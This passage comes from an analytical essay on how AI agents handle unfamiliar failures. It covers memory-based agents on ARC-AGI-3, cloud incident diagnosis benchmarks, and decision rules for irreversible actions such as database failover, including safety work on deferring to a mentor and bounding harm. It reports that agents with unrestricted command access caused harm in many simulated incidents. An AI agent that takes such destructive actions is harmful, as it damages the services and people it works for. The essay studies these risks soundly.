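Success rates also count every failure equally, however severe. Suppose a success is worth +10 and an ordinary failure -2. A memory that raises the success rate from 79.5% to 90.2% adds about 1.3 to the average utility per task. If, in one of every 86 tasks, the same memory also turned a success into a permanent loss worth -100, that gain would disappear, but the reported success rate would fall only to 89.0%. A reader could not tell this memory from a good one using any of the average scores above. The experiments are good evidence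 about which memory designs help an agent finish ordinary tasks, but much weaker evidence about which ones prevent disasters.

### Writing a model of an unfamiliar game

Other experiments test whether an agent can work out how a new environment behaves. One is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can choose from up to seven actions, but nobody tells it what the actions do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and a strategy that works on one level may fail on the next. The main score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people, so experimenting blindly lowers the score. In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%.

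In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) built an agent that writes its model of the game as a Python program. The program predicts the next screen from the current one and the chosen action. The agent replays every recorded action through the program and corrects the program wherever a predicted screen differs from the real one. It then uses the program to search for a plan. As the agent carries out the plan, a helper compares each new screen with the prediction and stops at the first difference.

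That last step is a simple test for surprise. In a game where each action has one definite result, a single wrongly predicted cell proves the model is wrong, so the agent doesn't need a probability threshold. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 58.1% on the 25 public games and fully solved 15 of them.

A follow-up, Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), tested which parts of this design matter. In the simplest version, the agent kept only a written description of the game. The other versions added a program, then repeated requests to simplify it, and finally a fixed program structure with tools for replaying recorded actions. The agent could write and run temporary code in every version. The table shows scores in percent.

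| | Description | + Program | + Simplification | + Replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring the agent to write its model as a program lowered the score in three of the four settings. The version with replay checks scored highest in all four, sometimes by very little. Each version played each game only once, so small differences may be luck. Still, the results suggest that writing a model as code is less valuable than testing it against recorded cases. Passing that test only shows that the model fits what has already happened, so a model of a database could reproduce every past incident and still be wrong about a new one.

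Stronger language models need less of this structure. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the version with only a written description completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

Scores have risen quickly since then. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, all from November 2026. These scores depend heavily on the setup. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the system also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The list uses the higher-scoring setup for GPT-6, so the other top results probably depend on a similar one.

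Astra recorded each game's rules in a compact notation of its own, along with object positions and its unfinished plans. When it could run code, it also wrote programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one to find a path, others for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the screen. In the setup that preserved its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

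Current AI systems can build an accurate model of an environment they have never seen, at least when it is small and follows fixed rules. ARC Prize notes that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. A failing database may behave differently each time, and the agent may not see its full state. An agent that fails a level in the games can restart it with some loss of efficiency, but a bad failover may be irreversible.

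### Old beliefs on a new level

The best ARC-AGI-3 agents use a memory of past cases as well as models. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a complete log of the game and writes code to search the log, model the game and plan. The log is its memory of cases, which it uses to build and correct its models. The agent scored up to 97.4% on the public games.

Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, examined what a coding agent keeps when a new level begins, using seven runs with three language models. The agents never reused or rewrote 74% of the programs they had written before the level changed. When they rewrote one, they tended to keep the rules of the game and replace details such as the size of the board. An agent could safely abandon a program because the log still contained the evidence needed to write another.

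The worst mistakes came from beliefs that had been true on the previous level. In one game, two markers move as mirror images, and the direction that brings them together reverses from one level to the next. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent used the old direction on a level where it was wrong. In one run, the agent corrected the direction, then used the corrected value on the following level, where it was wrong again. In the other two, the agent rewrote its program so that the direction had to be supplied each time. On the next level, it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions.

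This is negative transfer, in which earlier experience worsens performance on a new task. Checking the belief against the old level would not have revealed the mistake, because the belief was correct there. A database agent could make the same mistake by storing "the replicas are three seconds behind" as a fact about the database, when it should store an instruction to measure the delay before every failover. But it can do this only for quantities it knows may change, and trying both values is an option only when the wrong one does little harm.

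Other work finds similar problems with retrieved memories. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that reuse a skill after conditions have changed because nothing prompts them to test it again. It also cites a benchmark with a changing environment, in which agents kept on average well under 40% of their memory up to date. In *LifeMem* (2026), agents with unsorted memories retrieved more irrelevant past runs as they learned more tasks, and grouping runs by structure reduced the harm. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that most methods give agents retrieved experience without testing whether its assumptions still hold.

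### Retrieval compared with understanding

None of these experiments compares how the same agent handles a problem first with retrievable records of past episodes and then with an explicit model built from those episodes, when neither the records nor the model covers the problem. Two other papers come fairly close.

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) includes retrieval as one way to predict an action's effect. In one example, the agent had records of successfully picking up a bottle of soap from a shelf and predicted that a similar action would succeed, but nothing happened. In another, it had records of connecting wires in a circuit and predicted that a new command would connect two more, but the environment didn't accept the wording. Both times, the search found relevant cases, but the agent missed the condition that made the new action impossible. These are selected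 failures, so they don't show how often retrieval goes wrong.

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) tests agents on tasks and then quizzes them about the environment, such as where things are and how places connect. Using the language model GLM-4.6, an agent that kept its experience directly in the prompt scored 61.2 on the tasks and 52.4 on the quiz. Agents using three systems that stored and retrieved memories instead scored much lower on the tasks, between 39.3 and 51.3, but only slightly lower on the quiz, between 46.2 and 51.7. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the same pattern, and one memory system slightly raised its quiz score.

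The memory systems therefore harmed the agents' task performance much more than their knowledge. Even the agents that completed the most tasks answered only about half of the questions correctly. Similarly, a long record of successful repairs is poor evidence that the database agent understands the database well enough to predict what an untried act would do.

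## Diagnosing outages with past incidents and system models

AI agents already face costly and unfamiliar failures when they help run large online services. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that an hour of downtime during a sales event cost Amazon up to $100 million. When a service fails, its operators want to find the cause (diagnosis) and get the service working again (mitigation). Engineers can sometimes mitigate a failure without diagnosing it, for example by undoing a recent change before anyone knows why it did harm.

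### Two routes to a diagnosis

A case-based agent can search old incident reports for similar symptoms and propose the causes that engineers found then. This approach depends on good records. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn free-text reports from three cloud providers into structured records. The models extracted basic facts, such as the affected service, its location and the start time, with 75% to 95% accuracy, depending on the provider.

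An agent can also reason from a model of the system. A dependency graph shows which services each service relies on, and a causal graph shows which changes can cause others. The agent compares the graph with live telemetry, which consists of logs (messages from programs), metrics (measurements such as memory use) and traces (the path of each request through the services).

Suppose customers of an online shop get errors at checkout. The checkout service calls a payment service, which shares a machine with a backup job that has used up all the memory. The agent can follow the dependency graph from checkout to the machine even if this failure has never happened before. But if nobody added the backup job to the graph, the agent may stop at the payment service and blame it.

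### How RCACopilot uses past incidents

*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) describes RCACopilot, an early retrieval system from Microsoft that appeared at the EuroSys conference in 2024. When an alert arrives, the system runs a procedure that engineers wrote for that type of alert, which collects the relevant logs and metrics. A language model summarizes them. The system then converts the summary into an embedding and compares it with those of past incidents:

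similarity = 1 / (1 + *d*) × e^(-α × *t*)

Here *d* is the distance between the two embeddings, *t* is the time between the two incidents, and α sets how quickly old incidents lose weight. The language model receives the most similar incidents and their causes. It either picks the one with a matching cause or names a new cause, and it explains its answer.

Discounting older incidents makes sense because causes tended to return quickly. In a year of incidents at Microsoft, 93.8% of recurring ones came back within 20 days. If α is 0.3 and time is in days, an incident from 20 days ago has 0.2% of the weight of an equally similar one from today. Such a steep discount suits a bug that recurs until someone fixes it, but it would soon leave almost no weight on a rare disaster such as the data loss in the database example.

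The cause was new in 163 of the 653 incidents, or 25%. RCACopilot classified 76.6% of the incidents correctly (a micro-F1 score of 0.766). Its macro-F1 score, which gives every cause equal weight, was 0.533, so it did worse on rare causes. Without past incidents, the language model classified 2.6% correctly. Part of that gap is probably because a model can hardly reproduce a company's fault labels if it has never seen them.

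The study gives an example of a new cause but does not report accuracy for new causes separately, and the overall accuracy of 76.6% is a poor guide to it. If a quarter of the test incidents had new causes, the system could have diagnosed anywhere from 6% to 100% of those correctly and still reached the same overall accuracy. RCACopilot is therefore good evidence that retrieval helps with recurring failures, but almost no evidence about whether it helps with novel ones.

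### High scores for wrong causes

Tran and colleagues collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that revealed the cause or the mitigation, and asked eight language models to predict the cause and mitigation from the title and a short summary. They scored each prediction by its similarity to what the engineers had written. Three of the scores count shared words and phrases, and a fourth, BERTScore, compares embeddings of the words.

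These scores can be high even when the answer is wrong. In July 2022, Google customers couldn't attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in the load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. One model's diagnosis was an unspecified problem with "the backend service, API, or database". It still scored well because it shared many words with the engineers' description, such as "file upload" and "users". Descriptions of causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is a symptom that the summary already mentions, so a model can score well by copying A even if it is completely wrong about B.

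The researchers therefore checked the answers of three models by hand, on 25 incidents from each of the five services.

| | Correct causes | Correct mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 26% | 16% |
| All three | 26.4% | 25.9% |

GPT-4.1's average BERTScore for causes was between 79.8 and 82.0 on every service, but only 27% of the causes the researchers checked were correct. Of the 99 correct causes, most were vague, and only seven matched the engineers' account precisely.

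The models also rarely withheld an answer for lack of evidence, declining to name a cause in 16 of 375 predictions and a mitigation in six. This is a serious weakness in an agent facing a novel failure, which needs to recognize when it lacks the evidence for an answer. The models had no telemetry, and a skilled engineer might also struggle to find the cause from a short summary, so their low accuracy is less serious than it looks. All three are also well behind the current best models.

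### Removing the past incidents

Tran and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 the five most similar past incidents for each new one. Its BERTScore for causes rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points on Azure, Google Cloud and GitHub, while its score for mitigations rose by 2.0 to 3.4 points. Past incidents may be more useful for deciding what to do than for working out what went wrong. But this evidence is weak, because the retrieved reports could have led the model to copy the engineers' wording without improving its advice.

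*Leveraging Resolved Incident History for LLM-Assisted Software Bug Diagnosis* (2026) found much larger gains when it tested an agent on 1,172 reported issues in the Dataverse software project. A language model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 1.

| What the agent could retrieve | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|
| Structured records of past incidents | 0.931 |
| Information organized around the system's documentation | 0.526 |
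| Ordinary chunks of text | 0.325 |
| Nothing | 0.238 |

Here, records of past failures were far more useful than descriptions of how the system should work. But such a comparison is fair only if the agent can't retrieve the fix for the issue it is diagnosing. Even then, a high average score could come mostly from bugs that closely resemble earlier ones.

### Reasoning without a history

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested diagnosis from a system model without past incidents. They gave six openly available language models the alerts from a single fault and a graph of the system's services, data stores and machines. Each model had to propose three hypotheses, each naming the faulty component and the type of fault. They did 48,000 runs on two systems, one with 24 components and five types of fault, the other with 60 components and 15 types.

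The best of the six models, Qwen3-32B, had the right answer among its three hypotheses 36% of the time on the smaller system and 9% on the larger one. Random guessing would have achieved 6% and 0.4%. All six date from 2024 or 2025 and are small by current standards, so these figures don't show what today's best models can do with a good graph.

The models' diagnoses were often more accurate when the researchers left out alerts from traces, apparently because those alerts led the models to concentrate on calls between services and neglect other connections, such as a shared machine. Letting the models explore the graph step by step didn't reliably improve their diagnoses, but it did help some of them describe a possible path for the failure. On the smaller system, the share of Llama 3.3's runs with at least one valid path rose from 61% to 73% with one method of exploring and 78% with another.

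The researchers identified 16 kinds of reasoning failure and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 runs. Four were especially strong signs of a wrong answer:

- settling on one hypothesis too early
- repeating steps without making progress
- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief after later evidence contradicted it

A correct answer was at least 45% less likely when one of these reasoning failures was present. The failures may not explain the whole difference, because difficult incidents might cause both bad reasoning and wrong answers. Still, they point to a problem that the formulas for model-based rules leave out. Even with an accurate graph, a language model can ignore evidence that Bayes' rule would count against its hypothesis.

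### Using old cases to choose what to check

Companies already combine case-based and model-based diagnosis. According to *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026), diagnosis agents at Microsoft retrieve past incident records, dependency graphs and live alerts before proposing a mitigation.

In *OpsMem* (2026), an agent draws hypotheses from past incidents and tests them on the live system. During a database incident at Huawei, it found two possible explanations in its memory, either too much work or idle connections taking up all the available slots. Two agents ran checks, which weakened the first explanation and supported the second. In a separate test on 120 incidents in sequence, an agent that added each validated diagnosis to its memory got nine more exactly right than one whose memory stayed fixed. The gains in successive groups of 30 were zero, three, one and five. These gains are consistent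 with learning but too few to establish a trend.

Li and colleagues pair their repair playbooks with a short architecture summary that describes the application's components and how they depend on one another. A playbook might refer only to "the affected service", and the summary helps the agent work out which service that is. If no playbook fits, the agent proposes a cause, works out what else would be true if that cause were right, and checks whether it is. Across 11 applications, the agent's accumulated memory cut the time needed to resolve recurring faults by 52%.

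They also warn that raw incident history can reduce accuracy, because the agent may fixate on the cause of an old incident that only had similar symptoms. Since Riddell and colleagues found the same tendency in models without any incident history, removing the history wouldn't eliminate it.

The hybrid score adds support from cases to support from models. In these systems, as in *Diviner*, past cases instead influence what the agent checks first, and live evidence determines what it believes. This division is sensible when checks are quick and informative, but it gives no guidance when they are inconclusive and the agent must act anyway.

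Combining the two approaches doesn't guarantee accurate diagnosis. *Bridging Temporal and Textual Modalities* (Park, 2026) describes a system that combines live metrics with a search over 3,249 documents about past incidents. On six sets of multiple-choice questions about causes, its accuracy ranged from 20% to 49%, where guessing would give 20% or 25%. Park didn't test the system without the search, so we don't know how much the past incidents helped. Park also notes that the system may be less effective on novel failures.

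A better experiment would remove every record of a particular cause from memory, then give the same agent the same incident under four conditions: with past cases, with a system model, with both, and with neither. Li and colleagues did something similar for the search step in their test of 30 unfamiliar incidents. Extending that test to the final repair would show whether false matches lead to harmful actions.

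### Restoring service without a diagnosis

A correct diagnosis is helpful but often unnecessary for repairing a system. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 failures in live test systems. Each agent submitted a diagnosis, then tried to repair the system. Depending on the agent and its language model, 38% to 73% of diagnoses were correct and 40% to 79% of repairs succeeded.

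After a correct diagnosis, agents repaired the system 68% to 89% of the time. After a wrong one, they still succeeded 22% to 62% of the time, because they could match symptoms to a suitable fix without knowing the cause. This gap probably overstates how much a correct diagnosis helps, since some failures are easier both to diagnose and to repair.

*SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents during continuous operation, with noisy alerts and overlapping faults. The agents often located the faults but rarely repaired them promptly as the load increased, and the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. *Diviner* points out that a correct diagnosis is of little value during an incident if it arrives after the mitigation.

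Some mitigations work for many causes. When a configuration change delayed Gmail messages in April 2022, Google engineers rolled it back and restored service within 65 minutes. A rollback can work before anyone knows which part of the change caused the problem. Shifting users to another region can help whether the original region has a bad disk, a broken cable or a faulty update.

Suppose a service is failing in one region. An agent assigns a 40% probability to a bad change that affects only this region, 35% to failing hardware and 25% to excessive traffic. Shifting traffic to a second region would solve either of the first two problems, but if the cause is excessive traffic, it would overload the second region too.

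| | Bad change (40%) | Failing hardware (35%) | Excessive traffic (25%) | Chance of success | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back the change | +10 | -2 | -2 | 40% | +2.8 |
| Shift traffic | +10 | +10 | -50 | 75% | -5 |

Shifting traffic is more likely to work, but rolling back has the higher expected utility because shifting could spread the outage. If the agent then checks the traffic and finds it normal, the probability of a bad change becomes 53% and that of failing hardware 47%. Shifting then has an expected utility of +10 and rolling back only +4.4, so the agent should shift traffic even though it still doesn't know the cause.

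The agent only needed to learn whether traffic was excessive, because nothing else could make shifting dangerous. A system that returns only the most probable cause would have identified the bad change as the cause both times and recommended a rollback. Rules that score acts suit this problem better, whether they use cases, models or both, because they can compare each act's effects under several explanations.

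Acting without a diagnosis does not always work, though. In one failure that Clark and colleagues built, services wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and retry up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processor time makes requests time out, and the retries then keep the system overloaded after the shortage has ended. Removing the original trigger would not end the overload. An agent has to understand the cycle well enough to break it, for example by limiting retries.

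### Evidence on harmful mitigations

A familiar repair can also make an outage worse. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) describes a restart that corrupts unfinished work and a rollback that removes a healthy replica from use just as demand rises. It recommends that agents also consider gathering evidence, calling a person or deliberately doing nothing. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, similarly describes the danger as a "wrong change at the wrong time".

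*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) tries to measure this danger. It counts an action as harmful if the service falls more than 10% further below its performance targets for over 30 seconds. In simulated incidents, agents with unrestricted access to system commands caused harm in 77% of cases, compared with 4% when they could use only a limited set of actions that software checked first. In experiments on running systems, the restricted agents caused no observed harm, while the unrestricted ones frequently did.

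The 77% comes from a simulation that used a model of agent behavior and deliberately assumed that damage to central services would spread as far as possible, so it doesn't estimate how often real agents do harm. The comparison is better evidence that restrictions help than that unrestricted agents are usually destructive. The definition of harm also treats a minute of slow service and a permanent loss of data as equally harmful.

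Repair benchmarks can miss harm. Clark and colleagues check whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. An agent could pass after causing a second outage and fixing it, and a healthy system may still have lost data.

Incident records can have a similar gap. The mitigation labels in Tran and colleagues' data describe the actions that resolved each incident, with no separate field for attempts that failed or made it worse. Suppose engineers tried a rollback in 40 incidents. It restored service in 30, for a utility of +10 each, and spread the outage in the other ten, for -50 each. The average utility was -5, but an agent with records of only the 30 successes would calculate +10. An agent needs records of every attempt and its result, including attempts that engineers later reversed, to learn from them when a rollback is dangerous.

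## Acting when a mistake cannot be undone

An agent can learn which repairs are dangerous from records of harmful ones, but when the harm is permanent, collecting many such records does too much damage. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts agents with chatbots, whose users can notice a wrong answer and ignore it. An agent's actions change the outside world, and an early irreversible action can limit every later attempt to correct it.

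All three kinds of rule already account for the size of a loss through its utility. High stakes affect the choice of rule because they magnify the effect of errors in probability. Each percentage point added to the chance of data loss lowers the expected utility of failing over by about 1.1. Irreversibility also makes waiting valuable, because an agent that waits can usually still act later.

### The worst result in memory or under any model

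A very cautious agent can judge each act by its worst past result or its worst expected utility under any model, whichever is lower. The agent chose to fail over when it considered only the worst expected utility under its models, but it chooses differently when it also considers past results.

| | Worst past result | Worst model | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail over | -100 | +8 | -100 |
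| Restart | -5 | -20 | -20 |
| Freeze writes and call a person | -2 | -2 | -2 |

The agent freezes writes. It decides this without using probabilities or similarity weights, so errors in them can't mislead it. But it treats close and remote cases alike, and it compares single past results with averages over many possible results, which makes its remembered cases look more alarming than its models' predictions.

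The rule also penalizes acts with long records. If an act has a 1% chance of disaster each time, a memory of 100 uses has a 63% chance of containing at least one disaster. For an equally dangerous act with only two recorded uses, the chance is 2%, so that act would probably look safe.

### How likely data loss must be

A less extreme approach is to calculate how likely data loss must be before freezing writes becomes the better choice. Failing over has an expected utility of +9.3 under the models. If *p* is the chance that it loses data instead, the two acts are equally good when

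(1 - *p*) × 9.3 - *p* × 100 = -2

This gives *p* = 11.3 / 109.3, or about 10%. The threshold falls as the possible loss grows, and would be 1.1% for a loss of 1,000.

The catch-all hypothesis had a similar threshold, but the agent had no good way to estimate its probability. Here, the past data loss provides a rough estimate. Similarity-weighted frequencies give a 57% chance of another loss. If the agent has only 20% confidence in that figure and otherwise sees no danger, the chance is still 11%, so the agent should freeze writes. A close precedent only has to make a 10% chance of data loss credible, which is much easier than showing that a loss is likely.

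One bad case isn't enough to rule out an act. If the agent remembered 100 equally similar failovers and only one had lost data, the estimated chance of data loss would be 1%, and failing over would be the better choice.

Restarting is also worse than freezing here. It has a utility of -20 if the disk is at fault and +5 if the network is, so it is better than freezing only if the probability of a disk fault is below 28%. Under the models, that probability is 67%.

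### Agents that assume the worst and defer to a mentor

The break-even test requires someone to think of the possible disaster. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that avoids disasters its designers never described. The agent ranks its models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case value over these models.

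The database agent would still fail over, however pessimistic it was, if its list contained only a disk fault and a partition. Cohen and Hutter's agent has a far larger list, containing every model that a program could run within chosen limits on time and memory. For any event *E* that a program can detect within similar limits, the list includes a model that makes the same predictions as the true model until *E* first happens, then predicts a reward of zero forever.

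As long as *E* has not happened, no evidence can distinguish the twin from the truth, so its posterior remains a fixed fraction *c* of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the twin. Then any plan that would immediately cause *E* has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible. The agent chooses another plan or, if every plan scores zero, lets a mentor act. The mentor can be a person or a policy that the designers know to be safe.

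If *w* is the prior probability of the true model, the chance that the agent is never the first to cause *E* is at least

1 - (1 - β) / (*c* × *w*)

Suppose *w* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.01. To reach 99%, β must be 0.99999, so the agent has to consider models with very little probability.

The agent also defers when it estimates that the mentor could do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the chance of deferring tends to zero. These results require the true model and the mentor's policy to be on the agent's lists. Enormous lists make this plausible, but they also make the calculation intractable. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

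The theorem's guarantee covers only events without a precedent, and any act is unprecedented if it is described in enough detail. Failing over has happened before, so the guarantee doesn't rule out the agent doing it again. But if the description includes these particular symptoms, the failover has no precedent and the guarantee applies.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, address this by measuring how long a program must be to recognize an event. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes a reward of -*L* is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it could lose much more than it could gain by trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value drops to -1 or below. If *L* is 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger the handover.

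The agent is never the first to cause an event *E* if

*L* ≥ 2^(*K*(*E*) + *C*)

where *K*(*E*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes *E*, and *C* is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the *L* required, so the agent can guard against simple kinds of disaster more easily than complicated ones.

This agent is simpler than Cohen and Hutter's, and Ebtekar and Cohen prove how quickly it catches up with its best mentor. They also prove an upper limit on how often it hands over control for safety. This limit grows with *L* and can be very high. If the agent discounts each future step by 10%, *L* is 999 and the true model has a prior of 0.01, the limit is about 46,000 handovers. The ideal agent also cannot be computed, and it avoids beneficial novelties along with dangerous ones.

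### Bounding the probability of harm

An agent can check each proposed act and reject it if the chance of harm is too high, instead of choosing a whole plan pessimistically. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this with consulting a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is true. A vote can approve a harmful act if the member with the true theory is in the minority. Using the highest estimate of harm from any member would prevent this, but would let a member with an absurd theory block every act.

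When a mistake cannot be undone, an agent can use the highest estimate of the chance of harm among the plausible theories. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, it can multiply each theory's posterior probability by the chance of harm the theory predicts, and pick the theory with the largest product. After enough observations, the true chance of harm is no higher than this theory predicts. But the agent doesn't know how many observations are enough, and the result may not hold if the system changes, because the distribution is then no longer fixed.

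Without that assumption, the agent ranks its theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The highest chance of harm among these theories is the bound. It holds at every step with a probability of at least 1 - δ, provided that

α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

Suppose the database agent assigns 65% to a disk fault, 32% to a partition and 3% to the replication bug. Failing over has a 0.1% chance of losing data under either of the first two and a 90% chance under the bug. The weighted average risk is 2.8%, so an agent that uses this average and rejects acts with a risk above 10% would allow the failover. With α = 0.01, the agent keeps the bug among the explanations it considers, so its upper bound on the risk is 90% and it rejects the failover. With α = 0.05, it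 drops the bug, so the bound falls to 0.1% and it allows the failover.

The right α depends on the prior probability of the true theory, which the agent doesn't know. If the true theory is not on the agent's list, its prior is zero, no α will work, and the guarantee fails. A surprise gives the agent reason to suspect this kind of misspecification.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a simulated game with ten actions, where a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. With a small α, the agent rejected almost every action, so it rarely died but earned little reward. It rejected few actions and died often when α was close to 1. At intermediate values, the bound performed much like the ordinary average. Even a check that uses the true probabilities can be too lenient if the agent acts repeatedly, because 25 acts that each carry a 10% chance of disaster have a 93% chance of causing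 at least one.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such a check as a guardrail for other AI systems. It suggests that the guardrail also reject questions whose premise is extremely unlikely, because its estimates are unreliable in those cases. Under this rule, if the database agent's situation was one it had considered extremely unlikely, that would itself be a reason not to fail over.

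A later version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), argues that its training method is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. Safety here is relative to what the available data imply, not to the true state of the world, so the guarantee excludes honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. The database agent would be making that kind of mistake if it failed over.

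### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Suppose an agent has two untried acts, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. It can't safely find out which is which by trying them. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent ask a mentor what to do. They want the total probability of catastrophe to approach the mentor's, while the share of decisions that require help falls to zero.

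Their agent needs no probabilities over models of the world. It assumes that advice carries over between similar situations. If *m*(*x*) is the mentor's act in situation *x*, and μ(*x*, *a*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking act *a* there, then for some number *L*

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) - μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Following the mentor's advice from a similar situation is then almost as safe as asking again. This resembles the smoothness condition for similarity weights, but it concerns advice instead of an act's past results.

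The assumption isn't enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many small sections, and the correct act in each section is unrelated to the correct acts in the others. An agent that rarely asks the mentor has to guess in most sections. Over a long enough period, it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

A guarantee is possible if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known family that is simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes were recoverable. The agent learns which policy in the family best fits the mentor's answers. Before taking an action that this policy recommends, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor recommended the same action, and asks the mentor if it finds none. Its extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking then both tend to zero.

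Both fall slowly when situations have many features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the share of decisions that require help is *T*^(-1/(4*n* + 2)) for *T* decisions and *n* features. For a million decisions, the bound is 10% with one feature but 72% with ten. An agent with 500 log features would get almost no benefit from the theorem.

The agent also never observes how safe its acts were. Suppose an engineer had recommended the failover that lost data. The algorithm would count the incident as approval to fail over in similar situations, and might not ask an engineer the next time. A database agent should therefore record the result of the failover along with the engineer's advice.

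*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn high rewards and whose actions can permanently change which situations they reach. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's over time. Earlier guarantees of this kind applied only when the number of situations was finite, so that an agent could eventually ask about each one.

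Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor and can only act or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives at most 1 and can be arbitrarily bad. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that rewards change gradually with distance from it. It can learn to do well over time by acting only when a situation is close enough to the familiar one and past results don't show that acting is harmful.

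If every situation is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can safely learn when to act, and the agent should always abstain. An agent that faces an unfamiliar failure alone is close to this position.

### Expecting more surprises

An agent can also learn from having been surprised before. *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin, 2013) uses this idea to defend caution by decision makers who know they can't list every possibility. Grant and Quiggin's 2012 working paper sets out the argument in detail.

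Each time people discover a possibility they had overlooked, they can infer that their understanding is probably still incomplete. If most past surprises were bad, a calculation that includes only known risks will be biased toward poorly understood acts. The strong form of the rule excludes any act open to bad surprises, as long as a secure alternative exists. Under this rule, the database agent would freeze writes if doing so is secure.

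Grant and Quiggin recognize that the strong rule can be too cautious. It even rules out paying for a study of a risky act's hidden dangers, because if the study reveals a serious danger and the agent rejects the act, the agent ends up worse off than if it had chosen the secure act at once. Their modified rule allows a risky act if the agent can add a fallback that limits the damage. For example, the database agent could check the other replicas, fail over if they are up to date and keep writes frozen if they are not. Grant and Quiggin prove that the modified rule does better than the strong one if a bad surprise is less likely than not and the cost of the fallback is small enough.

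An agent that trusts its models would never run this check. Under both of the database agent's models, the new primary will have the recent data. If either model is right, the check can't change the choice and has no value. The agent can see why the check is worthwhile only if it considers that both models may be wrong.

The inference from past surprises is weaker than it looks, however. An agent can never observe that it has overlooked nothing, so one surprise could support caution forever. The inference also applies to freezing writes, which may have undiscovered dangers of its own. A better version would count how often each kind of act has led to a result that no model included. In *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, Grant and Quiggin derive their approach from axioms, but these can't show which acts are open to bad surprises.

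### Waiting and checking

The replica check shows how to calculate the value of waiting. Suppose it takes as long as a short freeze, lowers the agent's payoff by 2, and always detects whether failing over would lose data. If it would, the agent keeps writes frozen and ends up with -2; otherwise it fails over and ends up with 9.3 - 2 = 7.3.

| Chance that failing over loses data | Fail over now | Check first | Only freeze |
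|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +8.2 | +7.2 | -2 |
| 5% | +3.9 | +6.9 | -2 |
| 20% | -12.5 | +5.5 | -2 |
| 57% | -53.0 | +2.0 | -2 |

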